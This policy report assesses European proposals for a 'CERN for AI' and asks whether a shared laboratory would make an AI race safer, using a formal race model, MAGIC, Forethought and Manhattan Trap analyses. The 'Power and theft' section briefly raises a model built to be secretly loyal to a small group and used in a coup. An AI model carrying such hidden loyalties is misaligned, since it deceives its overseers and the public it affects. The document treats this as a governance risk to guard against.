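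CFG endorsed the Frontier AI Initiative before its launch. It thought the non-profit structure would shield researchers from the pressure to "release or perish", and hoped that Britain, Switzerland and Canada would join, though none of them is among EFAI's seven founders. CFG also set conditions, including a precise mission, a leader with both technical and political skill, and decisions that do not require unanimity. Another condition, that the laboratory do security-sensitive research in-house and protect it from theft, fits poorly with EFAI's commitment to open science. The founders will need a rule, preferably agreed in advance, for handling results that are too dangerous to publish.

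There are other candidates for public support besides EFAI. *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* describes a competition run by SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation. Up to ten teams will receive as much as €25 million each, in stages, with some eliminated after every round. After two years, SPRIND will help up to three remaining teams raise as much as €1 billion each for a frontier laboratory. Funding several teams reduces the risk of choosing the wrong idea or director, which a single shared laboratory cannot easily do. But it divides the talent, and the winners would still have to raise most of their money from investors.

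### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours is the output of about 11,400 accelerators running without pause:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

If the chips were busy 80 per cent of the time, as CFG assumes for its own laboratory, the same work would take about 14,300 of them. In 2023, LAION petitioned for at least 100,000 accelerators. EFAI would have about 11 per cent of that number, and CFG's laboratory, with 400,000, would have about 35 times as many as EFAI.

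Companies have already passed LAION's figure. Elon Musk's xAI began using a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in 2024. Juijn and colleagues reported that xAI and OpenAI were each due to have a campus with 100,000 GB200 superchips by 2025, and that OpenAI and Microsoft planned much larger ones after that. A campus with 100,000 superchips holds 200,000 accelerators, so EFAI's yearly allowance would equal about 6 per cent of its capacity.

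These comparisons count all accelerators equally, but a new chip does far more work per hour than an old one. In 2024 the EU's shared supercomputers had about 32,000 accelerators, most of them from earlier generations. If governments give EFAI time on machines like those, the 6 per cent figure will considerably understate its gap with the companies. The gap will be narrower if they provide time on new machines. Any agreement between the states should therefore specify the type of chip as well as the number of hours.

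It should also specify when and where the laboratory can use them. A yearly allowance of 100 million GPU-hours would cover 100,000 accelerators for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This could be enough for a serious training run, but only if the accelerators were all in one machine whose owner was willing to turn other users away. If the same hours were split into small portions across seven national computers, the laboratory could run many modest experiments but no large one. A gigafactory might provide the large machine, and CFG had imagined the two projects working together in this way.

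The computing time may be worth more than the cash. On CFG's figures, an hour on one new accelerator costs about €3.20 if staff are left out and the equipment is written off over three years. At that price, the governments' contribution would be worth about €320 million a year, twice the €160 million from private partners. It would be worth less on older chips. The computing time is also the least certain of EFAI's resources, because the governments have only said that they plan to provide it.

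### CAIRNE's complaint about the name

Hoos and Irgens of CAIRNE accuse the Commission of adopting the name "CERN for AI" without the substance. Their six criteria give a fairly clear result for the gigafactories and a more mixed one for EFAI.

| CAIRNE's criterion | Gigafactories | EFAI |
|---|---|---|
| International treaty | No: a joint procurement agreement and contracts | No: an EDIC under EU law |
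| Independence, with public money only | No: consortia with mostly private money | Non-profit, but most of the starting money is private |
| A scientist and a political delegate from each state | No: consortia run the centres | Not so far: scientists have a place on an advisory committee |
| Substantial, stable funding | Substantial for construction | Five years of private money; states' shares undecided |
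| One site | No: up to seven | One laboratory, with computing time from several countries |
| Researchers come for a time and then go home | No: a service for outside users | Possible, though the founders stress keeping talent in Europe |

The committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). An advisory role is much weaker than the vote that CAIRNE wants scientists to have.

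The Commission has a reasonable case for its approach. Its broader AI strategy lists high-quality research and a large pool of skilled people among Europe's strengths, and calls on businesses to invest more. If Europe already has the scientists but lacks machines, the obvious remedy is to build them, and private investors can pay for more than the EU budget could. CERN also provides a machine for researchers from elsewhere. LAION wanted much the same thing, but with public oversight.

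CAIRNE is still right about the gigafactories. Physicists at CERN share a research programme as well as a machine, and member states govern both, whereas a gigafactory's customers will have no common purpose and no say in how it is run. CAIRNE's criticism applies less to EFAI, which has a research mission, the backing of several governments and a plan to bring people together, and a treaty could come later. EFAI's weakest point is its independence, because its private partners may have interests in what it studies. AMD, for example, would benefit if researchers developed their methods on its chips.

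### Chips, salaries and slow procurement

Public bodies have been slow to build. The call for gigafactory bids came 17 months after von der Leyen's InvestAI speech. At the growth rate CFG gives, the cost of developing a frontier model would have risen nearly sixfold in that time. EAIF expects the first gigafactories to open in 2027, but the terms allow 18 months after contracts are signed, so some may not open until the second half of 2028. A laboratory that chooses its chips when it applies for funding will probably open with old ones. It would do better to start by securing land and electricity, which keep their value, and order the chips as late as possible.

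Companies can also outspend almost any government. Microsoft was spending $19 billion a quarter on data centres in 2024. At that rate, it would have spent the equivalent of CFG's entire three-year budget in less than two quarters, and EFAI's first €1 billion in less than a week. CFG, citing the research group Epoch AI, warned that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train frontier models. EFAI technically has such a budget, but it has to last for several years and cover everything else besides training.

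Recruitment may be harder still. Of the AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe, 71 per cent still work there and more than 13 per cent have left for the United States, according to figures that Juijn and colleagues cite. Google DeepMind had offered some top researchers shares worth millions of dollars. At CFG's average of €500,000 a year, EFAI's private money would employ about 320 people, with nothing left over. Many academics also moved to companies to test ideas on a scale that universities could not afford, which is another reason for the governments to firmly commit to the computing time they have offered.

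Some researchers doubt that Europe should try to match the companies. In October 2026 the German government announced a deal with NVIDIA, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros, to bring more of its chips to Germany. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) had commented on it beforehand in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, thinks Europe lacks capital, entrepreneurs and workable rules, and does not consider compute the main problem. He would rather see Europe build efficient models and industrial applications than ever larger language models. Björn Ommer, who leads a computer-vision group in Munich, points out that frontier language models take far more resources than models for images and other kinds of data, and are also expensive to run and secure.

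This supports EFAI's decision to look beyond language models. Juijn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion while asking for about 30 times as much money. They advised Europe not to compete with American companies using the same method, because the companies had more experience, better machines and years of unpublished work. They also argued that most of those companies copied one another, so their research could all fail in the same way. They recommended that a public laboratory instead run three to ten programmes on neglected ideas. One might combine neural networks with formal logic, and another might design systems that engineers can mathematically prove will behave within set limits.

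But they did not think that new ideas would remove the need for compute. Researchers have found that many kinds of model improve with size and data, so a promising method would probably need a large machine before it could compete. A laboratory of EFAI's size could find such a method and demonstrate it on a small scale. It would then have to either persuade the member states to pay for the expansion or hand the work to a company. EFAI's founders clearly expect new companies to play a large part, as did the planners of the Frontier AI Initiative, who wanted to hand over successful projects once private investors could fund them. Europe might lose control of the result at that point. Mistral, its best-known AI developer, relied mainly on American venture capital in 2024.

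Juijn and colleagues also argue that a small investment is riskier than a large one, because users choose the best model and ignore the rest. That holds for a laboratory set up to sell a general-purpose model, but it is much less convincing for research, where a modest project can produce a method that everyone uses. Around €1 billion is therefore a defensible sum for long-term research, provided that the governments do not promise voters a rival to OpenAI.

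More public money could come from the EU's 2028–2034 budget. Paperjam's *Buck et Tluszcz réclament plus d'ambition européenne dans l'IA* reports that The 54, a coalition of scientists, entrepreneurs and investors, has asked European leaders to reserve substantial funds in that budget for AI. In the meantime, the EU can support EFAI's aims through its ordinary research grants. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists a 2027 grant topic meant to contribute to the Frontier AI Initiative, which requires close links with RAISE.

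## Checking whether a shared lab would be safer than a race

Many supporters of a CERN for AI claim that it would be safer than what exists now. They argue that companies and states competing to build powerful AI first have a reason to skip precautions that slow them down. A shared laboratory could end this competition by taking over its rivals' work, or ease it by giving them a share in the results. Its managers could then wait until a model was safe. The weak point in this argument is the claim that the laboratory would reduce competition, because many of the proposed laboratories would neither take over their rivals' work nor reassure them.

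### What the United States has done instead

The usual alternative to a shared lab is a national crash programme to build advanced AI before rival states do, often called a Manhattan Project after the American effort to build the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made this its top recommendation. According to MeriTalk, the commission called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to do this through contracts with AI companies.

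Congress does not appear to have created such a programme. In 2025, the commission's top recommendation was instead a new federal body for export controls and other economic measures, according to LatestLY. Its 2026 report makes 30 recommendations, with AI, chips and data security among the main subjects (Radio Free Asia, *美国会对华年度报告出炉*, 2026).

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is closer to a national version of the public-goods mission than to a race for AGI. The White House order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, but the programme's goal is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Several federal agencies are contributing (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*), and the programme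 had 297 projects by the end of its first year. Darío Gil, who runs it at the Department of Energy, has had to answer reports that it is taking money from other research.

Companies are doing most of the racing, and some have begun to worry about it. In September 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down, and it paused training of its most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Leading executives also signed a safety accord with Trump. These promises are voluntary, and that month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

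### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study how competition might lead teams to skip precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

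A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and that none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it has also made its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

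*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ / (*e* × *n*)

This holds for two or more teams, as long as µ is smaller than *e* × *n*. If µ is larger, teams gain too little from skimping, so they all take full precautions. A team with no rivals also takes full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know their own capability and when they know everyone's. With µ and *e* both set to 1, their formulas give the same result for these two cases:

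| Number of teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if teams know their own, or everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 3 | 67 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 4 | 75 per cent | 80 per cent |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, a result that surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead.

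More teams raise the risk if every team's capability is public. They also raise it if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, once *e* × *n* is larger than µ. More teams lower the risk only if each team knows just its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 5, for example, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues thought such cases were rare enough that the best advice was to encourage teams to merge.

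The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, there is one race with one winner, and all teams start with equal chances. Precautions always slow a team down, though real companies sometimes gain customers by being careful. The model still helps compare proposals because it makes clear what a new laboratory would have to change.

### Replacing the racers or joining them

With three equal teams that know nothing about one another's capabilities, and µ and *e* both set to 1, the risk is 67 per cent. If governments set up an equally strong shared laboratory and the three teams carry on, there are four teams and the risk rises to 75 per cent. If two of the three merge into the shared laboratory, two teams remain and the risk falls to 50 per cent. The race ends only if all three merge and nobody else is allowed to compete.

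A laboratory that joins the race could still help by reducing enmity. Since the formula multiplies *e* by *n*, a fourth team does no harm if it lowers *e* from 1 to 0.75. Enmity might fall if rivals owned part of the laboratory or could count on using its discoveries. Anyone who defends another frontier laboratory on safety grounds needs to explain why it would reduce enmity.

Most European proposals would add a laboratory without closing any existing ones. CFG's laboratory is meant to compete at the frontier eventually, so it would add another competitor to the race. EFAI is probably too small to win, so it would have little effect on the danger either way.

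### MAGIC and the ban it depends on

A few writers have proposed a laboratory that would replace the competing AI developers. In 2023 Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, suggested an "Island" where researchers would develop the most powerful AI in a controlled, centralised environment, without a profit motive. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis worked out a similar idea in more detail in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to stronger models, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

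Everyone else would have to keep the computation used to train a model below a limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Cloud companies already track large jobs, so member states would require them to block any run over the limit. Governments would also keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips to non-members or countries that broke the rules. Specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue.

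This plan depends mostly on the ban. *Taking control* (2023), a related policy paper, explains that the global cap on compute would let MAGIC do its research without being drawn into a race. Without the cap, MAGIC would be one more competitor, and its caution would make it a slow one.

Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately did not address whether the ban was politically feasible. They imagined that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and turn them into a treaty. That was already ambitious in 2023 and has become harder. Models much stronger than GPT-4 now have open weights, and no treaty can recall the copies already downloaded. People also evade chip controls. In November 2026 a US House committee accused China of using sophisticated smuggling networks to obtain advanced chips, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling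 and industrial* (2026).

A ban could still stop people from training much larger models. But as methods improve, developers need less computation for the same result, so Hausenloy and colleagues would keep lowering the limit on computation. Eventually the limit would affect research that looks harmless today. They also admit that leaks from MAGIC could be dangerous. If its researchers learned to get the same ability from a smaller model, a rival who obtained the method could use it to make a large model far more powerful.

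### A laboratory limited to safety research

Chatham House considers a less ambitious laboratory that would study safety without building frontier models. The lab could produce reliability tests for models, auditing tools, and datasets for detecting harmful bias. It might also negotiate access to models from several companies and compare them, which no single company can easily do.

Such a laboratory would not add a competitor, and it could reduce the risk in the race model. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determined µ, but they recommended directing research towards approaches in which skipping precautions gains a team little. Safety researchers could help by developing precautions that slow teams down less, though the racing teams would have to adopt them. Halving the slowdown would have the same effect as doubling µ and would cut the risk with three teams from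 67 to 33 per cent.

The laboratory would still have difficulty getting access to the companies' models. Without it, Chatham House warns, the laboratory may struggle to attract researchers. Safety research may also go better alongside the people building the systems. Governments could require companies to share information, as they do in aerospace, and some research into how models work internally may not need the latest models. Companies could fairly object to handing over copies of their models, since each copy increases the risk of theft.

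Even good technical research would prevent only some of the harms from AI. Some harms appear only once people use a system in a particular setting, and others depend on whose values it serves. Chatham House therefore sees the laboratory as a complement to regulation, which seems right.

### Why a national race may defeat itself

If the alternative to a shared lab is a race between countries, it matters whether a country could safely win. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that people who favour racing usually make. One is that the first state to build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and act to protect their survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

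China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their nuclear deterrents. If their spies could get in, they might steal the results and keep pace. If not, they would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. Even if the United States avoided war, it would have to control the system. For it to leave every other military behind, its AI would have to improve extremely quickly, which would give researchers very little time to work out how to control it. If they succeeded, whoever ran the project would have the same overwhelming advantage over the country's own courts, legislature and voters, and the United States could lose the democracy it was trying to defend.

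Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both get 10 points if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, that chance would have to be more than one in two. The case for cooperation therefore depends heavily on how much worse governments expect a race to be than mutual restraint.

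They also show how a rational state might race anyway. Suppose the United States is 90 per cent sure it can control superintelligence, but sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than a catastrophe, it will accept the 10 per cent risk of building over the 20 per cent risk of holding back. This is why reassurance that a rival will not build superintelligence matters so much. Public pledges, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic made in September 2026, help a little, but Katzke and Futerman consider them a relatively weak form of commitment.

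Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make war over Taiwan more likely.

*The Manhattan Trap* is a convincing reply to people who expect AI to give the winner of a race a decisive advantage. It is a weaker one to those who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, because in their view losing would not leave a country defenceless. The paper also doesn't show that governments need a shared laboratory, since they could agree not to build superintelligence and check on one another without one. Katzke and Futerman think this is practical because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But the two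 may be hard to tell apart, because the leading models are commercial products and training the next one could look much like training something more dangerous.

### Would the United States and China join?

Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and neither country has an obvious reason to join a shared lab. Chatham House also thinks it is harder to start an international body now than it was after the Second World War.

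Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has tried to design a project that the US government would accept, modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation for satellite communications. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that CERN and the Manhattan Project are poor precedents because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

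Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project in which the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States could decide most questions alone, but some, such as releasing a model's weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and companies would do the development under contract.

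The United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or start a rival project. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it assumes that the United States would refuse to include it. China could join later, and Taiwan would also be left out of the founding group to make that easier. Countries that stayed outside but stopped training frontier models would get a share of the equity and cheap, restricted access to the project's AI. If China declined, a larger Western team would be racing a Chinese one. In the race model, going from three teams to two lowers the risk, but a 50 per cent increase in enmity cancels the benefit. An alliance that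 shut China out of AI trade could well cause such an increase.

### Power and theft

Ending the race would also end the competition that keeps developers in check. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No other developer would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and outsiders would probably get worse access to advanced AI. With fewer independent experts watching, someone could more easily build a model secretly loyal to a small group and use it in a coup.

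A treaty could limit what the project does and let many companies sell services based on its models. But Forethought points out that a government can reverse these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to serve its customers to survive. International control is a better safeguard than a national project's promises. Forethought's later proposal would split the encrypted weights among the founders and give each founder's leaders a switch to shut down the data centres. Forethought tentatively prefers this arrangement to the other feasible options, but still worries about bureaucracy and abuse of power, and giving one country 52 per cent of the vote does not remove that worry.

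The effect on theft of model weights is harder to judge. One project has fewer systems to secure than several, and more money to secure them. But it is also a more attractive target, so attacks might come earlier and from more determined thieves. Forethought expects that merging projects would keep weights away from weaker attackers but might not stop China. International membership would make the weights even harder to protect.

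Hausenloy and colleagues find the Manhattan Project reassuring because the US military kept it secret even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Katzke and Futerman treat it as a warning, since Soviet spies obtained key information from it. The designers of a central laboratory should probably assume that some secrets will leak. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sensibly recommends preparing in advance for stolen weights and for attempts by insiders to seize power. It also recommends having a separate team estimate the risk of catastrophe at every stage, so that the people managing the risks don't assess their own work.

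### Faster progress

A public laboratory could bring dangerous AI closer by putting more money and chips into building it. Forethought accepts this risk. The international project it proposes would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could pause without losing its lead. Even a pause of a few months could be valuable if AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

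The plan works only if the leader stops. Forethought's earlier research note gives good reasons to doubt that it would. China might respond by speeding up, and politicians who had funded the project to beat China would find it hard to explain a pause. A laboratory should therefore agree in advance which test results would make it stop and who could order it to continue. This objection hardly applies to a safety laboratory, although some of its discoveries might also help developers build stronger models.

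### An inspectorate instead

Some campaigners for binding limits on AI consider a CERN for AI a distraction. In their view, the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, and more research will not supply either. They want governments to agree on red lines first and then create an agency to check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities. They argue that a new laboratory that lagged behind the AI companies would restrain nobody, and that persuading the companies to merge would be far harder than setting up an inspectorate.

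The race model gives them some support. If inspectors could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk would be no more than 10 per cent, however many teams were racing. No company would have to close, and careful companies would not have to fear that their rivals were neglecting safety.

Nobody can yet measure an AI system's safety the way nuclear inspectors measure uranium. An inspectorate would need reliable tests and ways to confirm what a data centre was training. A safety laboratory could develop both. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for both a CERN-like body for safety research and an equivalent of the IAEA. At an AI summit in India in 2026, he and OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured an institution modelled on the IAEA. MAGIC would also need inspectors, because its monopoly would depend on catching anyone who broke the ban.

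If Armstrong and colleagues are right that teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are, inspectors should publish whether each developer is following the rules, but not how capable its unreleased models are.
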